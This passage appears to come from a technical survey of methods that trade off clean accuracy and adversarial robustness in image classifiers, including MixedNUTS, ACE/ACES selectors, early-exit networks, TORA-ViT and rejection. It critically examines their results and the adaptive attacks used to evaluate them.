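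## MixedNUTS and the use of the robust model's confidence

A mixture with a fixed weight works because the robust classifier $h$ tends to be more confident when it is right, even under attack, than when it is wrong on a clean image. MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to exploit this difference further. It keeps both classifiers frozen, adds no other network, and changes only how their logits are converted into probabilities before averaging. The conversion uses four constants that a short search can find.

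The method depends on $h$ having this pattern of confidence, which Bai and colleagues call the benign confidence property. They checked for it in published robust models with different architectures and training losses, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In every model, the median margin was higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones, on both clean and attacked images.

### Reducing the standard classifier to a vote

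The standard classifier $g$ shows the opposite pattern, as it is often more confident in a wrong answer under attack than in a right answer on a clean image. Temperature scaling can partly correct this. Dividing $g$'s logits by a temperature $T$ below 1 makes $g$ more confident on every image. This raises the probability of the right class on clean images that $g$ classifies correctly, but adds almost nothing to the wrong class on attacked images, where its probability is already close to 1.

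Bai and colleagues take this to its limit, $T=0$, where $g$'s output becomes a one-hot vector, with probability 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. The output then no longer reflects how confident $g$ was in its prediction.

The vote also discards useful information, because $g$ is usually less confident when it is wrong on clean images. But the temperature made little difference when Bai and colleagues compared three values on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with clean accuracy held at 82.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.3% at $T=1$, 41.4% at $T=0.5$ and 41.6% at $T=0$, a spread of three images.

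The stronger argument for the vote is that it simplifies the system. Any classifier that outputs a class can serve as $g$, including a large vision-language model that doesn't expose its probabilities, and the mixture follows a simple rule.

### The threshold rule

Let $y$ be the class that $h$ ranks first, and $k$ the class that $g$ predicts. From here on, $H_i(x)$ is the probability that $h$ assigns to class $i$ after the transformation described below. The mixture's score is $(1-\alpha)+\alpha H_k(x)$ for class $k$ and $\alpha H_i(x)$ for every other class $i$.

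If $k=y$, the two classifiers agree and the mixture returns their common answer. If they disagree, only $y$ and $k$ can win, because $y$ has the highest score among the classes without the vote. The mixture then returns $y$ exactly when $\alpha H_y(x) > (1-\alpha)+\alpha H_k(x)$, or

$$H_y(x) - H_k(x) \;>\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Otherwise it returns $k$ (ignoring exact ties). The right-hand side is the margin that the lemma for fixed-weight mixtures requires. That lemma allows for the worst possible output of $g$, and a one-hot $g$ produces that output whenever it is wrong, so the lemma's sufficient condition is then also necessary.

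Although MixedNUTS averages the two models' outputs, it therefore effectively chooses between their predictions based on confidence. It keeps $h$'s prediction if $h$'s confidence in that class exceeds its confidence in $g$'s predicted class by a large enough margin, and otherwise switches to $g$'s. It never returns a third class, so it cannot correctly classify an image that both models get wrong.

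To choose their constants, Bai and colleagues use the confidence margin of $h$, which compares $y$ with $h$'s runner-up class instead of with $k$. The runner-up is at least as probable as $k$, so the margin is never larger than the gap in the rule. The margin is a safe substitute for the gap on attacked images because, if it exceeds the threshold, the mixture keeps $h$'s answer whichever class $g$ predicts.

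For clean images the substitute is too optimistic. Suppose $\alpha=0.8$, so the threshold is 0.25, and for a photograph of a cat $h$ assigns 0.45 to "dog", 0.35 to "fox" and 0.10 to "cat". The margin is only 0.10, so the method counts this as a mistake that $g$ can correct. But if $g$ predicts "cat", the relevant gap is $0.45-0.10=0.35$, which is above the threshold, and the mixture still predicts "dog". The proof that the simplified search maximises clean accuracy treats the two quantities as equivalent, but they are equivalent only when $g$ predicts $h$'s runner-up.

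### Reshaping the robust classifier's logits

Given the threshold rule, stretching all of $h$'s margins in the same way would achieve nothing, since the threshold could simply move with them. A useful transformation has to change their order, so that attacked images that $h$ gets right rank above clean images that it gets wrong. MixedNUTS does this in four steps, applied to $h$'s logits for each image:

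1. Normalise the logits so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (For ImageNet, the mean and variance come from the 250 highest logits only, because the many very unlikely classes would distort them.)
2. Add a constant $c$, which is negative in all the published models, and apply GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero.
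3. Raise the size of each result to a power $p$ and keep its sign. A power above 1 shrinks small numbers and enlarges big ones.
4. Multiply by a constant $s$.

In one formula, with $\text{LN}$ for the normalisation,

$$h^{M}(x) = s\cdot|u|^{p}\cdot\text{sgn}(u), \qquad u=\text{GELU}\big(\text{LN}(h(x))+c\big).$$

The softmax of $h^M(x)$ gives the probabilities $H_i(x)$.

Normalisation alone can reverse which of two images has the larger confidence margin. Bai and colleagues compare the logits $(0.9,\,1,\,1.1)$, where all three classes are close, with $(-2,\,1,\,1.1)$, where two classes are close and the third is far below. An ordinary softmax gives margins of 0.035 and 0.049, but after normalisation the margins are 0.51 and 0.033. Bai and colleagues suggest that close competition between two classes is more common when the prediction is wrong, and that lowering its margin relative to the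 first case therefore helps.

The table shows what the remaining steps do to three invented images, using the constants that Bai and colleagues found for CIFAR-100: $c=-2.14$, $p=3.57$, $s=0.612$ and $\alpha=0.986$. These constants give a threshold of $0.014/0.986\approx0.014$. For each image, the normalised logits of the other 98 classes are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Two highest normalised logits | Margin with ordinary softmax | Margin after steps 2–4 | If the models disagree, the mixture follows |
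|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 and 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.60 | $h$ |
| 3.2 and 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.004 | $g$ |
| 4.0 and 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.31 | $h$ |

In the second image, the shift and the power bring even the two highest logits close to zero. All 100 classes then have a probability near 0.01, so the mixture predicts $g$'s class even though $g$ has only 1.4% of the weight. A mixing weight as high as 0.986 would leave $g$ with little influence if the probabilities were untransformed, but with the transformation $g$ can still determine the prediction.

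The result for the third image is more surprising. Bai and colleagues describe the transformation as reducing $h$'s influence when two classes are close, but here $h$'s two highest logits are almost equal and the mixture still follows $h$. With these constants, the size of $h$'s highest logit matters more than its lead over the second. When $g$ predicts a class to which $h$ assigns a low probability, the rule amounts to following $h$ if its highest normalised logit is above about 3.4.

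This also limits the harm from using the runner-up in place of $g$'s class. On images like the second, $h$'s preference for its top class over every other class is below the threshold, so it doesn't matter which class $g$ chooses. The two quantities lead to different answers mainly when two classes are nearly tied well above the rest.

### Searching for the constants

What a user wants is the highest clean accuracy for a given level of robustness. Measuring the mixture's robustness for every possible set of constants would mean attacking it hundreds of times, so Bai and colleagues replace this problem with one that involves only $h$:

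$$\min_{s,p,c,\alpha}\; \Pr\Big[m(X)\ge\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\Big[\underline{m}(Z)\ge\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big]\ge\beta.$$

Here $X$ is a clean image that $h$ gets wrong, and $m(X)$ is the margin of $h$ after the transformation. $Z$ is an image that $h$ still gets right under attack, and $\underline{m}(Z)$ is the smallest margin an attacker can produce on it. The objective is the share of $h$'s clean mistakes that are too confident for $g$ to overturn. The constraint protects at least a share $\beta$ of the images on which $h$ is robust. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 98.5% for the two CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the TRADES parameter or the weights of a soup.)

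The search goes as follows:

1. On 1,000 images, save $h$'s normalised logits for each clean image that it gets wrong.
2. Attack the same images with the two Auto-PGD components of AutoAttack, modified to return the perturbation with the smallest margin. Save the logits for each image that $h$ still gets right.
3. Take eight candidate values each for $s$, $p$ and $c$, which makes 512 combinations. For each one, transform the saved logits and find the margin $q$ that a share $\beta$ of the attacked images reach.
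4. Set the threshold to $q$, which gives $\alpha=1/(1+q)$. A lower threshold would protect more attacked images than the user asked for and leave fewer clean mistakes open to correction.
5. Choose the combination that leaves the smallest share of clean mistakes at or above its threshold.

Only the attack takes much time. It took about an hour on CIFAR-100 and just under three hours on ImageNet with one graphics processor, while the search over 512 combinations finished within ten seconds on a laptop. A user who wants a different balance changes $\beta$ and repeats only the search. Replacing $g$ requires no new search, because $g$ does not appear in the problem.

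The threshold depends on very few images, however. On CIFAR-100, $h$ classifies about 430 of the 1,000 attacked images correctly, and the 1.5% of these with the smallest margins, six or seven images, determine $q$. Bai and colleagues tested smaller samples and found that 300 images gave nearly the same result as 1,000, with 83.0% clean accuracy and 41.5% under attack on a subset of the test set. With 100 images, where 1.5% of the correctly classified ones is less than one image, the accuracies shifted to 85.1% and 39.5%, which is still usable but not the balance the user asked for.

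The test set on which Bai and colleagues report their results includes the 1,000 images used in the search. The search fits only four constants, so overfitting should be slight. On both CIFAR datasets, the mixture did about as well or better on images that the search had not used. On ImageNet, its accuracy on unused images was lower by 1.4 points on clean images and 2.9 points under attack. Bai and colleagues attribute this to variation between small samples, and a difference of that size could arise by chance with 1,000 images.

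For CIFAR-10, the best values of all three constants, $s=5$, $p=4$ and $c=-1.1$, lie at the edge of the search range. A wider range might therefore give a better mixture, though Bai and colleagues warn that large powers can cause numerical errors. They also report that three different robust CIFAR-10 models led to nearly the same constants, which would let a user copy the constants when $h$'s gradients are unavailable. However, $s$ and $c$ reached the same edge for all three models, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the best values are similar across models.

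### Where the assumptions may fail

The simplified problem matches the original one only under several assumptions. The first is that whenever $h$ classifies a clean image correctly, $g$ does too, so the search can ignore images on which switching to $g$ would do harm. Bai and colleagues consider exceptions exceedingly rare, but there could be more on ImageNet, where $g$ gets about 14% of clean images wrong. Exceptions make the chosen constants less than ideal for clean accuracy but do not weaken the robustness constraint.

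The transformation also has to preserve $h$'s predicted class. GELU dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, so it can reverse the order of two low logits, but this hardly ever changes the predicted class. The transformation lowered $h$'s clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.27% to 93.25% and left it unchanged on the other two datasets.

A less plausible assumption is that $h$'s margin is independent of whether $g$ is right. An unusual photograph is likely to be hard for both models, so $g$ may be wrong more often on the images where $h$ is least confident. In that case, the search overestimates what $g$ can correct. Bai and colleagues suggest counting only $h$'s mistakes on which $g$ is right, but the search would then have to be repeated for each new $g$.

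The CIFAR-100 results provide a rough joint check of these assumptions. The search predicted that half of $h$'s 2,478 clean mistakes would fall below the threshold. If $g$ is right wherever $h$ is, it must also correctly classify 1,616 of the images $h$ gets wrong to reach its accuracy of 91.38%. Correcting half of these 1,616 would add 808 correct answers, and the mixture gained 786. The assumptions appear to work well enough for this pair, although their errors could have cancelled out.

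The assumption about attacks has a more measurable drawback. To save time, the search attacks $h$ with normalised logits only, then reuses those perturbations for all 512 transformations. An attacker who knows the final transformation can find perturbations that produce smaller margins. Bai and colleagues tested this by attacking the transformed CIFAR-100 model and recomputing the objective with the same $s$, $p$ and $c$. Protecting 98.5% of the attacked images from these stronger perturbations required a lower threshold, which raised the share of $h$'s clean mistakes that $g$ could not overturn from 50.0% to 66.7%.

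Bai and colleagues conclude that the search works despite the mismatch. The published robustness figures partly support that claim. With exact worst-case margins, the mixtures would keep at least a share $\beta$ of $h$'s robust accuracy. They keep 98.0% on CIFAR-100 and 98.1% on CIFAR-10, against a target of 98.5%, and 98.2% on ImageNet, against a target of 99%. Each falls short by fewer than 30 images. $\beta$ therefore sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy only approximately, and the resulting mixture still needs to be measured under attack.

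### Accuracy and cost

For each dataset, Bai and colleagues took the most robust model on the public leaderboard at the time as $h$ and paired it with a strong standard model. Both CIFAR mixtures use a ResNet-152 as $g$. Wang and colleagues trained the robust CIFAR-100 model with synthetic images. The ImageNet mixture combines a robust Swin-L with a standard ConvNeXt V2-L. The evaluation code that Bai and colleagues released uses all 10,000 test images for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 images for ImageNet.

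| Dataset | $h$ alone, clean | $h$ alone, AutoAttack | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The mixture gains clean accuracy on all three datasets and loses about one point of robustness. The gain is 7.86 points on CIFAR-100, but only 1.92 and 2.56 on the other two. This is partly because $g$ is 16 points more accurate than $h$ on CIFAR-100, compared with about five points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet.

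Most of the improvement comes from tuning the transformation's constants. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a mixture without the transformation reached 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% under attack. Applying a plain GELU to the logits, without tuned constants, gave 77.9% and 40.4%, while the full method gave 82.8% and 41.6%. The choice of clamping function matters much less. Without a clamp, the search found a power of 10.5 that compensated, leaving 50.4% of $h$'s mistakes uncorrectable, almost the same as the 50.0% with GELU. Bai and colleagues prefer GELU because it allows smaller constants, which avoids numerical trouble.

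With the same two CIFAR-100 classifiers, adaptive smoothing was 2.1 points more accurate on clean images than MixedNUTS and 3.1 points less robust. But MixedNUTS doesn't require training a network on attacks, and it avoids the 68 million parameters of the mixing network. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has almost the same clean accuracy as adaptive smoothing and is 1.65 points more robust, though a better $h$ could explain up to 0.4 points of that.

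MixedNUTS takes as much computation as running both classifiers. The next table gives the number of parameters, in millions, and the computation per image, in billions of floating-point operations.

| Dataset | Parameters, $h$ alone | Parameters, MixedNUTS | Operations, $h$ alone | Operations, MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267.2 | 499.5 | 121.0 | 151.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 266.9 | 499.5 | 77.6 | 107.6 |
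| ImageNet | 198.0 | 394.5 | 68.1 | 136.9 |

Bai and colleagues emphasise that the extra computation can be as low as 25%. That figure is for CIFAR-10, where $h$ needs an unusually large amount of computation and $g$ needs comparatively little. The increase is 39% on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet the computation doubles for a gain of 2.56 points in clean accuracy.

Better robust models have appeared since. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a single network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy is four points higher than the mixture's under AutoAttack and 1.5 points lower on clean images. A user could make that network the new $h$, but would have to run the search again.

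### A larger TRADES model as a baseline

Because MixedNUTS runs two networks, Bai and colleagues tested whether a single robust network of the same total size would do as well, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They first repeated their earlier comparison between fixed-weight mixtures and TRADES, using WideResNet-34-10 networks, and added a curve for MixedNUTS by varying the share of robustness to keep. The MixedNUTS curve lay above the curve for the mixture without a transformation, which lay above the one for TRADES.

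They then trained a larger TRADES network to match the mixture's parameter count, computation and capacity for parallel processing, keeping all other training settings the same. The larger network was no better than the original in clean or robust accuracy, and Bai and colleagues conclude that extra computation alone does not guarantee better performance.

This is true, but the baseline is too weak to show that a larger network could not compete. As they say, the settings were probably unsuitable for the new size. Adversarial training is sensitive to such settings, and a network that gained nothing from extra capacity may need a different schedule or more data.

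Results from other groups suggest that a larger network helps under the right conditions. According to RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained for CIFAR-100 with 50 million synthetic images has 72.58% clean accuracy and 38.83% under AutoAttack. Their much larger WideResNet-70-16, the robust half of the CIFAR-100 mixture, scores 2.64 points higher on clean images and 3.84 points higher under attack. Mixing adds far more clean accuracy than that, but no robustness. A fair test would give the larger TRADES network its own tuning and additional data, which would be expensive. That expense is the more convincing part of Bai and colleagues' case for mixing.

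A related weakness of the main results is that the gain over $h$ alone reflects extra data as well as the mixing, because the standard CIFAR models were pretrained on outside photographs. For a user who already has both models, the extra data is an advantage.

### Attacks built for the mixture

The two changes that make MixedNUTS work also make it hard to attack with gradients. A one-hot vote stays constant as an attacker alters the image until $g$'s prediction switches, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't help the attacker fool $g$. The clamp has a similar effect on $h$, because GELU is nearly flat for most of the shifted logits. Ordinary AutoAttack could therefore overestimate the system's robustness because of gradient masking.

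Bai and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a differentiable stand-in for the mixture (with $\sigma$ for the softmax):

$$\tilde f(x) = \log\Big((1-\alpha_d)\,\sigma(g(x)) + \alpha_d r_d\,\sigma(h(x)) + \alpha_d(1-r_d)\,\sigma(h^{M}(x))\Big).$$

The stand-in uses $g$'s ordinary probabilities in place of the vote, so the attacker can see which changes to the image would move $g$ towards a wrong class. For $h$, it mixes untransformed probabilities with transformed ones. Bai and colleagues set the untransformed share, $r_d$, to 0.9, so the attack bypasses most of the transformation but not all of it. The stand-in has its own mixing weight $\alpha_d$, found by running the search without the clamp and with the other constants set to have no effect.

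The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack use the gradients of $\tilde f$, but an attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction of the real mixture. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it attacks the real mixture directly.

The partial bypass lowers measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% ($r_d=0$) to 41.80% ($r_d=0.9$). The 42.97% figure is higher than the 42.67% of $h$ alone, so an evaluator could have concluded from it that adding a non-robust model had increased robustness. With the bypass, Square Attack succeeded on no image where the gradient attacks had failed.

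The stand-in replaces $g$'s vote with ordinary probabilities whatever the value of $r_d$, so it helped the attack somewhat even in the test with $r_d=0$. The drop therefore reflects only the masking from $h$'s transformation and does not measure how much an attack without any stand-in would have overestimated robustness.

Bai and colleagues also built a second version of the attack that works with standard software. AutoAttack expects a single output from a model, whereas the first version needs two, one for gradients and one for predictions. The second version combines them in the expression

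$$\tilde f(x) + \text{StopGrad}\big(f(x)-\tilde f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the real mixture and $\text{StopGrad}$ tells the software to treat its contents as a constant when it computes gradients. The value of the expression is $f(x)$, while its gradient is that of $\tilde f(x)$. The two attacks differ slightly because the first also computes its loss from the stand-in, and the second computes it from the real output.

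The second version was slightly weaker on every dataset, measuring robust accuracies of 70.08%, 41.91% and 58.62% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, against 69.71%, 41.80% and 58.50% for the first. Bai and colleagues report the lower figures as their main results but used the second version for their leaderboard submission. RobustBench therefore shows two robust accuracies for each CIFAR mixture. The lower one, which it labels the best known, comes from Bai and colleagues' original evaluation, so the leaderboard does not provide an independent check.

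The close agreement between the two versions is also limited evidence, because both use the same stand-in with the same constants. Neither attack directly uses the threshold rule, which gives an attacker a more precise target. Since $g$ is easy to fool, the attacker could pick a wrong class $k$, make $g$ predict it, and focus the rest of the attack on bringing $H_y-H_k$ below the threshold, repeating this for each promising $k$. By the margin lemma, such an attack could succeed only on images where $h$'s margin can fall below the threshold. The jump from 50.0% to 66.7% in the recomputed objective indicates that attacking the transformed model lowers those margins further than assumed in the original search.

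## Sending each input to one of two models

Instead of averaging two models, a system can pick one of them for each image. A component called the selector outputs $s(x)=1$ when the robust classifier $h$ should answer and $s(x)=0$ when the standard classifier $g$ should. If $g(x)$ and $h(x)$ now stand for the predicted classes, the composite is

$$F(x) = s(x)\,h(x) + (1-s(x))\,g(x).$$

The threshold rule in MixedNUTS is effectively such a selector, but it needs both models' predictions. A selector can also choose a model before $g$ runs, using only the image or $h$'s output.

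The composite is robust on an image $x$ of class $y$ if the model that the selector picks is right at every point $x'$ the attacker can reach:

$$\text{for all } \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon:\quad s(x')=1 \Rightarrow h(x')=y \quad\text{and}\quad s(x')=0 \Rightarrow g(x')=y.$$

A standard classifier is almost always wrong somewhere within the budget, so in practice the selector has to choose $h$, and $h$ has to be right, everywhere in the ball. A robust $h$ is not enough, because an attacker who cannot fool $h$ may still be able to change the image so that the selector chooses $g$.

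### Certifying the selector as well as the model

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, met this condition with proofs. In their architecture, ACE, $h$ is a certified network, trained so that a verification program can bound its outputs over the whole ball. The other model can be any accurate network, and ACE can use it without retraining it.

They used two kinds of selector. One is a separate network that learns to predict whether $h$ can be certified on the image. The other uses the entropy of $h$'s probabilities,

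$$\mathcal{H}(x) = -\sum_i H_i(x)\log H_i(x),$$

which is low when $h$ puts nearly all its probability on one class. The selector chooses $h$ if the entropy is at most a threshold $\theta$. It needs no extra network, but it does affect the training of $h$. According to the documentation of the group's code, eth-sri's *ACE*, users should retrain the certified network with an entropy term in the loss. For the separate selection network, they should start from a copy of the certified one.

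Certifying the composite then requires proving that $h$'s prediction stays the same throughout the ball and that the selector chooses $h$ throughout it. With the entropy selector, the second proof requires an upper bound on the entropy over the ball that is below $\theta$. The documentation advises against trying to certify $g$ too, since this is usually neither feasible nor successful. Images sent to $g$ therefore have no certificate.

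An example shows why the second proof matters. Suppose there are three classes and $\theta=0.6$. For a photograph of a cat, the robust classifier $h$ assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "cat", 0.05 to "dog" and 0.05 to "fox". The entropy is 0.39, which is below $\theta$, so the selector uses $h$'s prediction, which is correct. An attacker then finds a perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. $h$ is still correct, with a margin of 0.55, but the entropy is now 0.69, so the selector sends the image to $g$. If the same perturbation makes $g$ predict "dog" with a probability of 0.99, the composite also predicts "dog".

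A fixed-weight average with $\alpha=0.7$ would have withstood this attack, giving "cat" 0.525 and "dog" 0.437. Averaging limits $g$'s influence to its weight, whereas with a hard selector, $g$ alone determines the output as soon as the entropy crosses the threshold. Raising $\theta$ to 0.7 would protect this image, but more of the clean images that $h$ misclassifies would also stay with $h$.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm, the best-known ACE composite has 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues report that earlier certified methods lost much more clean accuracy for similar certified robustness. The composite's certified accuracy is still low. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% against perturbations twice as large (4/255).

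### Smoothed selection on ImageNet

Verification programs of this kind do not scale well to large networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, therefore replaced both the certified network and the selector with randomised smoothing classifiers. Their version, ACES, handles an image as follows:

1. The selector votes on noisy copies of the image.
2. If the vote clearly favours $h$, then $h$ votes on noisy copies too. The system returns the winning class, with a certified radius equal to the smaller of the selector's radius and $h$'s.
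3. If the vote clearly favours $g$, the system returns $g$'s prediction on the original image, with a radius of zero.
4. If neither side wins clearly, the system returns the class on which $g$ and $h$ agree. If they disagree, it abstains.

Because the guarantee rests on two statistical tests, each test may use only half of the permitted error probability.

The selector's radius can easily be smaller than $h$'s. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If $h$ assigns 99% of the noisy copies to the same class, its radius is $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx1.16$, ignoring the correction for sampling. If the selector chooses $h$ for only 90% of the noisy copies, the selector's radius is $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\approx0.64$, which limits the composite's radius to 0.64 as well.

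For ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues combined a smoothed ResNet-50 with a standard EfficientNet-B7, using the entropy selector and noise of 0.5. The radii in the table are Euclidean distances. The standard network classifies every image at $\theta=0$ and the smoothed network does at $\theta=1$, so the last row shows results for that certified model alone.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 | Images certifiably sent to $h$, radius 1.0 |
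|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100.0% |

At $\theta=0.3$, the composite is 11.6 points more accurate on clean images than the single certified model but loses 3.0 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0. At $\theta=0.1$, it gains 22.8 points and loses 14.0. All these percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images, so the 3.0 points would be 15 images.

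Entropy is a good predictor of which images $h$ can classify correctly. At $\theta=0.1$ and radius 1.0, the selector's choice of $h$ is certified for 31.8% of the images, and $h$ is certifiably right on nearly 90% of those. In ACE, a separate selection network worked much better than entropy, but with smoothing, the entropy selector did better than the network. The entropy selector also lets the user change $\theta$ without rerunning any network.

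The tradeoff is that the system is less robust on the images that $g$ answers. At $\theta=0.1$, the system certifiably selects $h$ for 45.0% of images even at radius zero, and $g$ answers most of the rest. An attacker can usually fool $g$ on those with a tiny perturbation, which hardly changes the output of a smoothed selector. True robust accuracy at radius 1.0 therefore lies between the certified 28.2% and roughly 45%, however well $h$ would have done on the other images.

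A single model could also gain clean accuracy by using less noise, so it is a fairer comparison than the last row of the table. Horváth and colleagues compare composites with such models by average certified radius, counting images without a certificate as zero. A composite with the same average radius as a single ResNet-50 with noise of 0.5 was 15.8 points more accurate on clean images. However, a few images with large radii can give the same average as many with small ones. The composite also used EfficientNet-B7 as $g$, which is a stronger network than ResNet-50. With a ResNet-50 as $g$ too, the composite still had the better trade-off, but by less.

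On CIFAR-10, using only ResNet-110 networks, the composites beat single networks at most noise levels. A single network came close when the noise at inference matched its training noise, but covering the whole range this way would require training many networks.

These results are more favourable than those for the certified fixed-weight mixtures, which did no better than a single smoothed classifier once both used the tighter radius. One likely reason is that averaging lets $g$ counteract $h$ on every image, which reduces every certified radius. A selector removes $g$ from the images that $h$ keeps, so $h$ loses certified radius there only when the selector's own radius is smaller. The drawback of selection affects the images that go to $g$. The extra computation matters little in the comparison, because a smoothed network already processes many copies of each image and $g$ adds only one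 more pass.

### Early exits from one network

Selection can also happen inside one network. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, added small classifiers, or exits, at several depths of an ordinary network, such as six in a ResNet-38 for CIFAR-10. The network returns the prediction of the first exit whose entropy is below that exit's threshold, or the final layer's prediction if no exit qualifies. Easy images leave early, which saves computation.

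The network needs adversarial training of its own. Its loss adds up, over all exits, the error on the clean image and the error on a perturbed version. Hu and colleagues generated these perturbed images, and the attacks they used for testing, in three ways:

- A single attack raises the loss of one exit.
- An average attack raises the average loss over all exits.
- A max-average attack runs a single attack on each exit in turn and keeps the image with the highest average loss.

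The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. For each network with exits, the last column gives the lowest of the nine accuracies that Hu and colleagues measured: seven under single attacks, one under the average attack and one under the max-average attack.

| Network and training | Clean | Attack on the final exit | Attack on the second exit | Average attack | Lowest of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
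| No early exits, adversarial | 83.62% | 42.29% | – | – | 42.29% |
| Early exits, standard | 92.43% | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Early exits, attacks on the final exit | 83.74% | 42.74% | 5.58% | 9.14% | 5.58% |
| Early exits, max-average attacks | 83.79% | 49.82% | 63.11% | 43.32% | 43.32% |

The system in the third row fails because one path is weak. Its final exit is about as robust as the ordinary adversarially trained network, and an evaluator who attacked only that exit would have measured 42.74% accuracy. Attacking the second exit lowers accuracy to 5.58%, because attacked images can leave through exits that the training did not protect.

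Training on max-average attacks closes this gap. The resulting network is 1.03 points more robust than the one without early exits and uses 27% less computation. However, its clean accuracy is only 0.17 points higher, still 8.6 points below that of the same design with standard training. The exits recover almost none of the lost clean accuracy, which is not surprising, since the system has no standard model among its choices.

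Even the one-point gain in robustness is uncertain, because none of the attacks includes the exit rule in its objective. A more direct attack would pick an exit, raise its loss, lower its entropy below the threshold, and keep the entropies of all earlier exits above their own thresholds. The last column also reports the lowest of nine separate accuracies. Counting an image as lost if any attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does, would probably lower this figure, since different attacks probably succeed on different images.

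### Gated adapters in a vision transformer

Li and Xu (2023) used a softer form of selection in TORA-ViT, the model introduced in *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers*. They froze a ViT-B/16 pretrained on clean images and added two small trainable adapters to each of its 12 blocks. The accuracy adapter learns from clean images, and the robustness adapter learns from perturbed ones.

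A gate in each block decides how much of each adapter's output to pass on. It compares the block's own features with those of the two adapters and computes, for each pair of image patches $m$ and $n$, a score $a_{mn}$ for the accuracy adapter and $r_{mn}$ for the robustness adapter. The accuracy adapter's share is then

$$\frac{e^{a_{mn}}}{e^{a_{mn}}+e^{r_{mn}}},$$

and the robustness adapter gets the rest. The gate can thus favour one adapter on one part of the image and the other elsewhere. In the examples that Li and Xu plot, the accuracy adapter has more influence on the background and the robustness adapter on the main object.

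Training takes nine passes through ImageNet. During the first six, Li and Xu train each adapter together with the gate, alternating between the clean and the adversarial objective. They then freeze the adapters and train only the gate for three more passes, giving the adversarial objective a weight of $\lambda$ and the clean one $1-\lambda$. A user who wants a different balance has to repeat that last stage.

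They tested the model with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, and with five steps of PGD, both at 1/255.

| $\lambda$ | Clean | FGSM | 5-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 48.4% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% |
| 0.9 | 80.3% | 74.2% | 57.5% |

Between the first two rows, robust accuracy under PGD rises by almost 15 points while clean accuracy falls by 0.4. This would be an excellent trade-off if it held under stronger attacks, but the attacks tested were mild. Their budget is a quarter of the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and increasing the number of gradient steps from one to five already lowers robust accuracy by 16.7 points at both $\lambda=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.9$. At $\lambda=0.9$, TORA-ViT is about two points more accurate on clean images and five points more robust than the robust mode of Rebuffi and colleagues' two-token network, which has nearly the same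 architecture. However, TORA-ViT was tested against an attack with a quarter of the budget and an eighth of the steps.

Much of the benefit also comes from having two adapters, regardless of the gate. An older method, AdapterFusion, combines the same number of adapters, but its gate does not distinguish between parts of the image. At $\lambda=0.9$ it reached 79.5% clean accuracy and 55.3% under PGD, so TORA-ViT's finer gate added 0.8 and 2.2 points. A single adapter trained for robustness reached only 72.3% and 30.1%. TORA-ViT needs 48% more computation than the network without adapters, which is less than running a second transformer of the same size.

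The gate is differentiable, so an attacker can run ordinary gradient attacks through it, which a hard switch would make difficult. Li and Xu report no attack that tries to shift the gate towards the accuracy adapter.

### Refusing to answer

When no model is trustworthy for an image, the system can refuse to classify it. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a classifier with a certainty score and a threshold. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains.

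They argue that the score should predict whether the model will be wrong, not whether someone has attacked the image. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classifies more than half of attacked images correctly, and there is no reason to refuse the ones it gets right. In their tests on such a model, older statistics for detecting attacks were poor at identifying its mistakes. Under PGD at 8/255, three of them scored between 0.46 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

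The usual score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class. Pang and colleagues compared it with what they call true confidence, the probability the model assigns to the correct class. True confidence serves only as a benchmark, because computing it requires the label. They set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. The table gives results for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under a 10-step PGD attack.

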